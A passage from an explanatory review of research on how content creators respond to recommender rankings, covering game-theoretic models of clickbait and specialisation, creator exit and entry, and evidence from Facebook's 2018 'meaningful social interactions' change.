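up to a limit of 1. Setting P = 2 and α = 0 gives (1 + γt)q, as above. The formula also shows what happens when more creators compete. With free gaming and α = 0, the average quality consumed is P/(2P − 1), which falls from 0.67 with two creators to 0.53 with ten. Each of the ten has a smaller chance of winning, so about 77% of them choose a quality below 0.1.

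Immorlica and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which all creators behave alike, provided that gaming takes some effort and users have the same tolerance. There are also equilibria in which creators behave differently. With three creators, for example, one may make no effort while the other two compete as described.

### Quality and gaming as complements

In the worked example, the videos with the most gaming are also the best made. Immorlica and colleagues call quality and gaming complements because more of one makes the other more worthwhile, so clickbait survives even though quality pays. If the cook improves her recipe, her viewers will tolerate a more shocking opening. If she doesn't add one, a rival who does will overtake her.

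With one kind of user, the result holds even without the linear formulas, as long as gaming takes some effort, but less than quality does for the same engagement. A creator who wants to win a given user will supply the least quality that keeps that user watching, and this minimum rises with the amount of gaming. When users differ in tolerance, the same reasoning gives a separate curve for each kind of user. Quality and gaming rise together along each curve, but not necessarily across all the videos on the platform.

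### Why costlier gaming can lower quality

Quality can fall when gaming becomes harder. In the table, it drops from 0.67 to 0.44 when γ rises from 0 to 0.5. The winning creator spends 0.67 on average in both cases, because this total depends only on the value of the prize and the number of competitors. When γ is 0, gaming is free and she spends the whole amount on quality. When γ is 0.5, she spends 0.44 on quality and 0.22 on gaming, because she would lose to her rival if she stopped gaming.

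Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in the linear model with one kind of user, the average quality consumed falls as gaming takes more effort, for any number of creators and any α above −1. It matches the result of ranking by quality only if gaming takes no effort. They suggest that platforms publish how their rankings work, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them.

That advice needs some caution. In the table, lowering the cost of gaming raises the quality of the videos but leaves the user's utility at 0. If α is 0.5 and t is 1, the user's average utility is 0 when γ is 0, 0.01 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.04 as γ approaches 1. So users do slightly better when γ is high, even though the videos are worse. A case for lowering γ therefore needs some other benefit of quality, as when careful fact-checking also helps people who never see the post. The cost of learning how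 a ranking works also differs from γ, because a creator bears it once and can use what she has learned in every video, whereas γ applies to each additional unit of gaming.

### Users with different tolerances

When the set of videos is fixed, always picking the most engaging acceptable video produces at least as much engagement as any other ranking. Immorlica and colleagues show that once creators respond to the ranking, a platform may get less engagement this way than by ranking on quality. Their proof requires users who differ in tolerance. If all users are alike, ranking on engagement always produces at least as much engagement as ranking on quality, as it does in the table.

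An example with two creators, free gaming and α = 1 shows why differences in users' tolerance for gaming matter. Half the users tolerate almost no gaming (t close to 0), and the other half tolerate more (t slightly above 0.5). The amount of gaming that wins the tolerant users would drive the others away, so a creator must choose which half to aim at. In the equilibrium that Immorlica and colleagues describe, each creator picks either half with equal probability. If she aims at the intolerant users, she uses almost no gaming and chooses a quality between 0 and 0.5. If she aims at the tolerant users, her quality is between 0 and 0.25 and her gaming is between 0.5 and about 0.63.

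Competition is weaker here because each creator aims at only half the audience. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the tolerant users, and the intolerant ones find nothing they are willing to watch. Average engagement is 0.21 for an intolerant user and 0.61 for a tolerant one, or 0.41 overall. Under quality ranking, every video is acceptable to everyone, the creators compete for the whole audience, and average engagement is 0.67.

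Immorlica and colleagues prove the general result for a large number of user types with carefully spaced tolerances, and their numerical estimates suggest that two types are enough. The spacing matters because, if some users were extremely tolerant, creators could get so much engagement from them by gaming alone that engagement ranking might do better. With N types spaced in this way and gaming that takes creators no effort, the average quality consumed is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. Easy gaming therefore protects quality only when users are fairly similar.

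In the example, quality and gaming rise together among the videos aimed at tolerant users. But those videos contain far more gaming than the others and have only half the average quality, so across the whole platform the better videos have less gaming.

### Can random recommendations be better?

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when there is only one kind of user and α is positive, users are worse off under engagement ranking than if the platform recommended acceptable videos at random. Suppose again that α is 0.5 and t is 1. With random recommendations, extra effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so everyone makes the plainest possible video, which is worth 0.5 to the user. Under engagement ranking with free gaming, creators add tricks until their videos are worth nothing to the user.

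This result depends on effortless content being worth something to users (α > 0). If α is 0 or less, users get nothing from either system. The assumption seems reasonable for home videos of pets, but much less so for investigative reporting, which is worth little without effort.

In the model, recommending content at random gives creators no reward for effort, so quality falls to 0. Users gain only because gaming disappears too. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a similar collapse in quality when an algorithm maximises relevance to the viewer without rewarding effort. It finds that a minimum quality standard partly restores the incentive. More able creators do just enough to meet the standard, and less able creators stop trying.

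When users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, engagement ranking can be better or worse for them on average than random recommendation. Immorlica and colleagues construct examples of both, with two kinds of user, in the watch-time version of their model. If the two kinds have similar tolerances, engagement ranking can be better. Creators who want to keep the less tolerant users have to offset their clickbait with quality, and the more tolerant users enjoy that quality while minding the clickbait less. If the tolerances are far apart, random recommendation is better.

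### Anger and favourites on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming in survey data from an audit of Twitter's ranking. The 1,730 participants had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the top ten in a chronological feed. The researchers measured gaming by the participants' ratings, from 0 to 4, of how angry each tweet's author seemed, and quality by the number of favourites, or likes, the tweet had received.

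They then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if angrier tweets always get more favourites and 0 if anger and favourites are unrelated.

| Feed | All tweets | Political tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

The correlations are all positive but weak, and all are statistically significant except the one for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that they may be weak because participants differed in how they used the anger scale.

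The main problem is that favourites are a poor measure of quality. A favourite is itself a form of engagement, and people may favourite an angry tweet because they share the anger. The correlation would then be evidence that anger attracts engagement, which is already an assumption of the model, but not that angry authors put more work into their tweets.

Part of the overall correlation between anger and favourites may also come from subject matter. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or other tweets separately. This suggests that political tweets tend to be angrier and to receive more favourites than the rest, which would produce a correlation even if anger and favourites were unrelated within each group.

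It is also unclear whether the model predicts a positive correlation here. Twitter's users surely differ in how much anger they tolerate, and the example with two kinds of user shows that such differences can make the correlation across a whole platform negative. Because a negative result would not have refuted the model, the positive one supports it only modestly. A stronger test would measure authors' effort directly, for instance by the time they spend on research, and compare it before and after a change in the ranking.

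In the model with one kind of user, the most engaging videos have the highest quality. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on how social media platforms choose what to show, cites evidence that seems to conflict with this result. In a leaked Facebook analysis from 2019, low-quality content had significantly higher predicted engagement. But the essay's measures of quality include whether a headline is misleading, so gaming counts against quality, whereas Immorlica and colleagues keep the two apart. The essay also warns that the Facebook correlation may result from selection. If a ranking penalises low-quality posts, only the most engaging of them will reach users, so the low-quality posts people see will be unusually engaging.

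Another of the essay's examples is harder to reconcile with the model. In 2019, "troll farms" ran some of Facebook's top pages and groups, mostly by reposting other people's successful content. The model assumes that every creator needs the same effort to reach a given level of quality, but someone who copies a good video needs almost none.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The model assumes that creators know what users like, how users' tolerances vary and exactly how the platform ranks content. Real creators have to infer this from view counts and may never reach the equilibrium. The model also assumes that creators care only about being recommended and about their costs. According to *Ranking by engagement*, most content on social media comes from people who enjoy making it and have little realistic hope of payment. These people may ignore the ranking.

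Users in the model can judge a video before they watch it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For a platform that ranks by clicks, they suggest reading negative utility as the point at which a user quits the platform, since users can't judge an article by its headline alone.

*Ranking by engagement* sketches a rival model without this assumption. Honest publishers run only true headlines, while dishonest ones can make a headline as intriguing as they like. A reader who clicks on a headline with appeal s gets s if the publisher is honest and nothing otherwise. Dishonest publishers keep adding intriguing headlines until readers are so sceptical that none of these attracts more clicks than the others. Headlines with appeal below a threshold κ (kappa) are all true, and above it the share of true headlines at appeal s is κ/s. At twice the threshold, for example, half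 the headlines are true.

The two models make different predictions about which content draws the most engagement. Immorlica and colleagues predict that, when all users are of one kind, it will be the best-made content, whereas the essay's model predicts that it will be the content least likely to be true. The first model seems better suited to jokes and pictures, which people can judge immediately, and the second to news and medical advice.

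Each user in the model also sees only one item, so one of the two creators wins everything. If a feed had room for both videos, neither creator would need to outdo the other. Because the game is played only once, creators have no reputation to protect. *Ranking by engagement* argues that traditional newspapers avoid the most sensational headlines because these would harm later sales. A video maker with regular subscribers may hold back for the same reason, but one whose viewers come entirely from recommendations has less reason to.

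Quality ranking requires the platform to know how good each video is, and Immorlica and colleagues describe it as an idealised baseline. Even their engagement ranking requires the platform to know which videos a user would refuse to watch, although they note that a click-prediction model could estimate this. They suggest that a platform could approximate quality ranking by asking a few users for feedback.

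Such surveys have mixed results. *Ranking by engagement* reports that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", and that answers to most such questions closely follow engagement. A newer Facebook prompt, which asks whether users would like to see more posts like the one shown, has apparently improved both retention and many objective measures of quality. But creators could game any of these signals. If a platform ranked videos by how informative viewers said they were, the cook might put on a white coat and quote some statistics. The table's figures for quality ranking are therefore better than any real platform could expect to achieve.

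This model does not include the cook's choice of subject. She can film her recipe more carefully or open the video with a bigger shock, but she cannot switch to a dish nobody else is making.

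## Does the response make content more alike or more varied?

If the cook can choose her subject, she can film what most people like and compete with everyone else who does the same, or film something for a smaller group and face fewer rivals. Both outcomes occur in mathematical models. The result depends on how hard it is to please different viewers with one video, how random the ranking is, and whether creators are rewarded for views alone or also for engagement.

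### Tastes and videos as vectors

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a vector, or list of numbers. Each number in a user's vector measures how much that user cares about some feature, and the matching number in an item's vector measures how strongly the item has it. The recommender predicts how well the two match by multiplying the paired numbers and adding the results, which gives the dot product of the vectors. If the features are baking and comedy, a user with tastes (0.8, 0.2) and a video with features (3, 1) have a predicted match of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

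Real systems learn the features from users' behaviour, so a feature may not match any subject people would recognise. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) put the typical number of features at 20 to 100 in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*.

### When one video can serve everyone

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, treat the direction of a video's vector as its genre and the vector's length as its quality. Each creator makes one video, and each user sees the video that matches best. A creator earns 1 for every user who sees her video and pays a cost equal to the video's length raised to the power β. This β is at least 1 and measures how steeply the cost rises. (It has nothing to do with the earlier β.)

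Suppose a platform has two users, a baking fan (1, 0) and a comedy fan (0, 1). A pure baking video (1, 0) is worth 1 to the baking fan and 0 to the comedy fan. A funny baking video (1, 1) is worth 1 to both, but its vector has length √2, or about 1.41, rather than 1.

| β | Cost of a video for one fan | Cost of a video for both | Cost per fan of the video for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
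| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Winning each fan takes fewer resources with the blend when β is below 2, and with the pure video when β is above 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that creators' behaviour also changes at 2, in equilibria where all creators choose their videos at random from the same probability distribution. Below 2, every creator makes the same equal mix of baking and comedy, and the videos differ only in quality, while above 2, creators make different mixes.

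Suppose there are two creators, β is 4, and both make blends. Competition drives the cost of the best blend up to 2, which is all that the two fans can bring in. That blend is worth 0.84 to each fan. A creator who switches to pure baking can offer the baking fan slightly more than 0.84 at a cost of about 0.5. She is certain to win that fan, who brings in 1, and keeps a profit of about 0.5, so the creators won't both keep making blends. If β is 1, the best blend is worth 1.41 to each fan. A pure baking video of the same value would cost 1.41 and earn only 1, so neither creator switches.

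The threshold is higher when users' tastes are closer together. For two equally large groups whose vectors are at an angle θ to each other, it is

β* = 2/(1 − cos θ).

For fans with nothing in common, θ is 90 degrees and the threshold is 2. At 60 degrees it is 4, and at 30 degrees about 15. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of creators, but it does depend on how production costs add up across features. If a video's cost depends only on its strongest feature, a creator can make a good baking video equally funny at no extra cost, so she never has to specialise.

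Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold from MovieLens, a public dataset of 100,000 film ratings by 943 users. The estimates generally fell when they described users by more features, because users looked more different from one another. Engineers might therefore affect how varied creators' work becomes when they choose the number of features, even if they are only trying to improve accuracy. The researchers based some of these estimates on random samples of 20 to 40 users because the calculation was too slow for the whole dataset.

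### Why specialists can keep a profit

In the example with β = 4, the model has an equilibrium in which both creators spend 0.5 and choose their mix at random, anywhere from pure baking to pure comedy. The creator whose video has more baking wins the baking fan and the other wins the comedy fan, so each earns 1 and makes a profit of 0.5. When all creators make the same mix, competition reduces their average profit to 0.

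Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, with two groups of users, an equilibrium has either one genre or infinitely many, because no creator knows which mix her rivals will choose. Creators therefore do not divide neatly into bakers and comedians. Two distinct genres appear only in the limit of infinitely many creators. Even then, each genre contains something for the other group unless the two groups' tastes have nothing in common.

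More variety is not necessarily better for users. In the equilibrium with β = 4, each fan watches a video worth 0.67 on average. If the two creators could not specialise, they would compete for both fans with blends, spend twice as much, and give each fan 0.75. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave the general effect on users open but note that weaker competition may lower quality. The profit from specialising may also attract other creators. The users bring in a fixed total revenue, so each creator's profit must approach 0 as more join.

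### Exploration can push creators together

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that users always see their best match. Real rankings often include some randomness, partly for the sake of exploration. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study what this does to creators in what they call an exposure game. Every video has length 1, so creators choose only the mix, and they try to be seen as often as possible. The probability that a user sees video i is

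exp(mᵢ/τ) / (exp(m₁/τ) + … + exp(mₙ/τ)),

where mᵢ is the video's match with the user and τ (tau) is called the temperature. When τ is close to 0, the user almost always sees the best match. When τ is very large, every video has nearly the same chance.

Suppose three creators make equal blends, (0.71, 0.71), for the same baking fan and comedy fan as before. If a fourth does the same, she receives a quarter of each fan's views, or 0.5 in total. She could instead make a pure baking video.

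| Temperature τ | Views for another blend | Views for pure baking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the specialist wins most of the baking fan's views because her videos are a better match. At the higher temperatures, the baking fan watches the rival videos much of the time anyway, and the specialist loses more views from the comedy fan than she gains from the baking fan. Hron and colleagues prove that, at a high enough temperature, when all creators cater to the average user, each has almost nothing to gain by changing. Exploration removes the advantage of a close match here, although people often expect it to help niche creators by giving unusual videos more exposure.

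Hron and colleagues then simulated the game using users' tastes from MovieLens and the music-listening dataset LastFM. Either 10 or 100 simulated creators repeatedly made small changes to increase their exposure. At a temperature of 1, the creators gathered around the same content in both datasets. At lower temperatures, they often formed several small clusters.

Specialisation did not necessarily favour minorities. In simulations on MovieLens data, where 71% of users are men, creators aimed more of their content at men when tastes were described by 50 features instead of 3.

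### Creators who want engagement

In an exposure game, a creator gains the same amount whether a viewer is bored or delighted. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) instead multiply the chance of being seen by how well the content matches the viewer's tastes, assuming that people spend more time with content they like. Each creator has a fixed budget of 1 to divide among the content's features.

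Suppose a ranking rule makes a video's chance of being seen by a fan proportional to its match with that fan, and the rival videos' matches with each fan add up to 1. A creator can put her whole budget into baking or divide it equally.

| Video | Views from both fans | Match with each viewer she reaches | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure baking (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half and half (0.5, 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

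A creator should mix baking and comedy if she wants views but only bake if she wants engagement, because a closer match brings both more views and more engagement per view. Acharya and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of their game, each creator puts everything into one feature. For the ranking rule with a temperature, the proof requires enough competition from other creators.

All the creators may still choose the same feature. Acharya and colleagues calculated equilibria for 100 creators and 15 features, using user tastes from MovieLens. At a temperature of 100, the creators all chose the feature with the greatest total appeal. They began to spread out at around 10 and were most varied at 0.01, the lowest temperature tested. Under the proportional rule, if each user likes only one feature, creators divide roughly as the audience does, so if 60% of users want baking, about 60% of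 creators make it.

In Hron and colleagues' model, creators had already gathered at a temperature of 1, but this temperature cannot be compared directly with those in Acharya and colleagues' paper. Doubling every match score has the same effect on the ranking as halving the temperature, so the temperatures depend on how each paper scales its vectors, and no single temperature makes creators specialise on every platform.

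The three papers differ mostly because they let different things vary. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model has no randomness, so costs and tastes decide whether creators specialise. Creators in it may all make the same mix even though the ranking always picks the best match. Hron and colleagues leave out costs, which gives the temperature a larger role. The number of creators also matters in their game. If there are two creators, the temperature is above 0 and the users' vectors contain no negative numbers, the only possible equilibrium in which each creator makes one definite video is for both to make the same one. Acharya and colleagues change what creators want. None of the three papers includes clickbait, so "engagement" here is always a sign that the viewer likes the video.

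Acharya and colleagues recommend low temperatures because, in their simulations, both users and creators do best when users see close matches. But their simulated platform already has full information about everyone's tastes, so exploration makes matches worse without adding information. On a real platform, exploration can reveal what users like.

### Do creators ever settle?

Creators who adjust step by step may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose two creators compete for one viewer who is worth 1, and making a video takes effort equal to its quality. As in the clickbait model, each can win by making a slightly better video than the other, so quality rises. As the effort approaches 1, one of them does better by giving up. The other can then cut her effort almost to nothing, after which the two start outbidding each other again.

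Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that their model never has an equilibrium in which every creator settles on one video. If real creators keep adjusting to each other in this way, their content may keep changing even when the ranking algorithm stays the same. A researcher who saw only the videos might wrongly attribute the changes to an algorithm update. The same problem can arise when creators choose a mix of features. Hron and colleagues give an exposure game with two creators and two features that has no such equilibrium.

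Acharya and colleagues tested how often creators settle if they take turns switching to their best feature, using 360 combinations of the number of creators, the number of features and the random starting point. The creators settled every time at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, and in 342 cases at 0.01. They settled in 269 cases when the platform always showed the best match, and in only 147 when it chose at random among each user's ten best matches with a temperature of 0.1. Rankings that gave users closer matches therefore sometimes left creators still switching at the time limit, though they might have settled later.

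A platform can also design its ranking so that creators settle on what to make. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) constructs a ranking rule under which creators always reach an equilibrium if each change they make improves their own position. The creators choose from a fixed list of possible items, which is simpler than choosing any mix. The rule sometimes shows a user nothing. Few platforms would want to leave a space empty, but Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz find that doing so is crucial to meeting their requirements of fairness and stability together.

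### When creators leave or join

A catalogue can also become more uniform because some creators quit. In a 2020 model by Mladenov and others, described by Hron and colleagues, creators leave if they get too little exposure. In a 2024 model by Huttenlocher and others, both users and creators can leave. According to Acharya and colleagues, Huttenlocher and others show that maximising total engagement is then NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

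De Pasquale and colleagues work through a small case with three creators and three groups of users.

| Group | Users | Value of Creator 1 | Value of Creator 2 | Value of Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the platform shows everyone their favourite, Creator 1 gets 95% of the exposure and Creator 2 gets 5%. Creators are likely to quit if their share falls below 10%, so Creator 2 probably leaves, along with Creator 3, whom nobody saw. Group 3 then loses its favourite creator, and the value of its best remaining video falls from 0.9 to 0.2, even though the platform's recommendations were the best possible for everyone.

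The platform can keep Creator 2 by showing her videos to some of group 2. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a minimum share for every creator would also force users to watch Creator 3, whom no group prefers. This doesn't happen if each creator's minimum depends on how much users value that creator.

They argue that such interventions can improve the whole system's performance over time, but their own numbers only weakly support this. If everyone sees their favourite, the total value to users is 189, and it falls to 182 after Creator 2 leaves. If the platform instead gives her 12% of the exposure, she has an 88% chance of staying, but about 15 people in group 2 must watch a video worth 0.4 to them instead of 0.9. Even if she stays, the total is then 181.4, slightly less than without her. At exactly 10% the total would be 183.5, but she would be as likely to leave as to stay. In this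 example, the case for keeping her depends mainly on how much weight the platform gives to a small group that would lose a great deal if she left.

New creators could replace those who leave, but they may have trouble entering. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, study creators who differ only in the quality they choose, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the best video wins a prize of 1, and a video of quality q costs 2q to make. With two established creators, each has a 2q chance of making a video of quality below q, for q up to 0.5. A newcomer who makes a video of quality 0.25 therefore has an even chance of beating each of them and a one in four chance of beating both. Her expected prize is 0.25, but the video costs her 0.5. No other quality would earn her a profit either, even though she has the same abilities as the established creators.

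Zhu and colleagues prove this for a broad class of rank-based rewards, provided that perfect quality costs more than the total reward. If the platform instead divides the reward in proportion to quality, a newcomer can profitably enter if the cost per unit of her first small amount of quality is below 1 divided by the total quality already on offer. If the established videos have a total quality of 0.5, for example, that cost must be below 2.

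Zhu and colleagues see some benefit in these barriers, because a fixed reward split among more creators would pay for less quality. But newcomers in their model cannot choose a neglected subject. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, specialists make profits, which suggests there may still be room for other creators.

### Users, recommender and creators as one system

Most of these models hold users' tastes fixed while creators adapt. De Pasquale and colleagues use control theory, the mathematics of systems that respond to their own outputs, to describe users, recommender and creators together. Each has an internal state x, such as a user's tastes, and produces an output y, such as clicks, rankings or videos. For a user u who receives recommendations yʳ, the state at the next step is

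xᵘ(t + 1) = fᵘ(xᵘ(t), yʳ(t)),

and the user's output is yᵘ(t) = gᵘ(xᵘ(t), yʳ(t)). Similar equations describe the recommender and the creators. Users' clicks and creators' videos feed into the recommender, whose rankings then affect both.

This framework covers exogenous feedback because the system now includes what creators supply. It doesn't specify the functions f and g, so researchers still have to find out, for example, how quickly a cook changes her subject when her audience shrinks. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that validated models of this kind are scarce.

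### Simulations in which nobody makes the content

Leaving creators out can change what a simulation predicts. In another of De Pasquale and colleagues' examples, users have opinions about a topic on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommender shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to the rest, and each recommendation moves the user's opinion towards the content. If each one closes a tenth of the remaining distance, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 will be at 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations. Users on the same side become more alike, while the two sides move apart.

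The researchers then replace a fifth of the recommendations with content chosen at random from the whole scale, and opinions stay away from the extremes. The simulation assumes that content at every point on the scale is always available, however rarely anyone sees it. If three creators made all the randomly chosen content and shared that fifth equally, each would get less than 7% of the exposure. In the earlier example, creators with so little exposure tended to quit, so the remedy might stop working because nobody was making moderate videos any more.

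Simulations that omit creators can also underestimate how varied content will be. If a recommender shows everyone the same few videos from a fixed catalogue, users with unusual tastes remain poorly served. On a real platform, a creator might notice those users and make videos for them, as the specialists do in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model.

### What real catalogues have confirmed

The datasets in these papers record the tastes of real people, but the creators are simulated or exist only in the equations. MovieLens can show that users differ enough for specialisation to be plausible under a given cost function, but not that film-makers have that cost function or that any of them changed genre because of a ranking. Hron and colleagues say that their model of creators' behaviour has been hard to test because researchers lack access to private platforms.

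None of the three vector papers tests its main predictions on a live platform. None compares what creators made before and after a platform changed its level of exploration, or measures whether specialists earn more than creators who aim at everyone. Hron and colleagues assume that creators control their videos' feature vectors exactly, but even a popular YouTuber with detailed audience statistics cannot see those vectors. All three papers also assume that every creator has the same abilities. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect stronger specialisation if creators' production costs differ, as they surely do between a trained baker and a stand-up comedian.

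The LinkedIn test on keeping creators active gives somewhat better support to the assumption that creators leave when they get too little attention, but it did not measure whether the posts became more varied.

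## Did publishers and political parties change what they produced for Facebook's feed?

After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, some publishers and political parties in several countries told the company that they were making more divisive or negative posts because these now did better. Their statements are the most direct evidence of exogenous feedback in news and politics, but hardly anyone has counted the posts. The best studies of what newspapers posted concern other changes to Facebook's ranking, in 2013–14 and 2022.

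### The 2018 change

Facebook's News Feed combines posts from friends, groups, publishers and parties in a single ranked list. On 11 January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who ran it, announced that posts from friends and family would get priority over public content. *Facebook Friends?* (Gruen and Townes, 2018) quotes his warning to publishers that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most distribution, while pages whose posts started conversations between friends would lose less. Publishers therefore knew what the new ranking favoured without having to infer it from their view counts.

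Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal company documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

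Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave each kind of interaction a number of points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A post that started an argument could therefore score higher than one that far more people liked.

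The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell, as predicted. But many users surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse.

### What publishers and parties told the company

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained in an email to a senior Facebook official that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before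 any multipliers. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble reaching people with its articles about animals and self-care.

Political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The team explicitly attributed this to the change in the ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they had tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

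Some European parties went further and told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. This would be a much larger effect than a change of tone, since a party that wins office may carry out its policies. But Hagey and Horwitz do not name a party or a policy that changed. Stars and Stripes (2021), which carried a Washington Post report on the same internal research, adds that mainstream parties in several countries complained of a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics", which they linked to the large influence of radical parties on Facebook.

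### How much the internal documents prove

The parties' statements are good evidence that creators detect what the ranking rewards, which is the second of the four links. A social media manager knows whether she wrote attacks because she believed the ranking favoured them, and several parties in different countries gave the same account.

These accounts are weaker evidence that the content changed, which is the third link. The Polish figure of 80% is one team's estimate of its own output, and the published accounts do not include a count of its posts. Parties that have become more aggressive also have a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, because it had built its business on posts that spread on social media and its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018.

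Facebook gave comments and reshares many points, but the ranking would favour anger only if angry posts drew more of them. An independent analysis for the Washington Post found some evidence of this in Poland. Before 2018, a mixture of positive and negative posts from the major parties did well, but afterwards their negative messages were more likely to be shared widely. This supports the parties' account, although Polish users may also have become angrier for other reasons.

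Outside events are harder to rule out in Spain. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before Facebook changed its ranking, and the clashes alone could have made people angrier.

There is little direct evidence for the last step, in which the changed content alters the pool of posts that Facebook's system ranks. This feedback is certainly possible, because a party's attack on its opponents becomes part of that pool. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. But this finding concerns what spread, and the data scientists did not separate posts that publishers had changed because of the ranking from posts that would have existed anyway.

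Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it does not address the parties' narrower claim that they wrote more attacks after the change. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that claim by saying that people would find ways to exploit any such optimisation.

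### The fixes that Facebook adopted and refused

Facebook staff proposed several ways to reduce the reward for outrage. In April 2019, a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He reported that political operatives and publishers said they relied more on negativity and sensationalism because the ranking favoured reshares.

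One part of the ranking, called "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank higher because of arguments it might start among strangers several reshares away. Early tests showed that giving this component less weight for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

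Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it significantly reduced MSI. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

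None of these fixes shows how quickly parties return to positive messages once attacks bring them less attention. The early tests measured how far false content spread, and party managers would have had little reason to change their posts while most of the ranking stayed the same.

### Reach and engagement after 2018

Most outside studies of the 2018 change measured how audiences responded or how many readers Facebook sent to news sites. These measurements can help show what the ranking rewarded, but not whether anyone changed what they produced.

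Kevin Reuning and his co-authors compared the Facebook and Twitter pages of local Democratic and Republican parties from January 2016 to August 2021. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with the Republican pages had risen on Facebook by autumn 2018, but not on Twitter. The researchers think Facebook's 2018 ranking change may have doubled total shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often.

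Meta, Facebook's parent company, called this implausible and pointed to a divisive election season. The comparison with Twitter weakens that objection, because an election should have excited Republicans on both platforms. But the two platforms have different users, and the rise came several months after the announcement. Reuning said that nobody could establish the cause without access to the algorithm. The researchers counted reactions to the posts, so their results do not show whether Republican parties wrote angrier posts.

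Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry…* (2019) reports figures for the first months of 2019 from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. Engagement with news was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. Stories about abortion, religion and guns did well, and "angry" was the most common reaction to political content. The most-shared story of the year so far was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. Its headline said "in our area" without naming the town, so people elsewhere probably thought he was near them. A local newsroom could easily have written that headline for its usual readers without thinking about Facebook's ranking.

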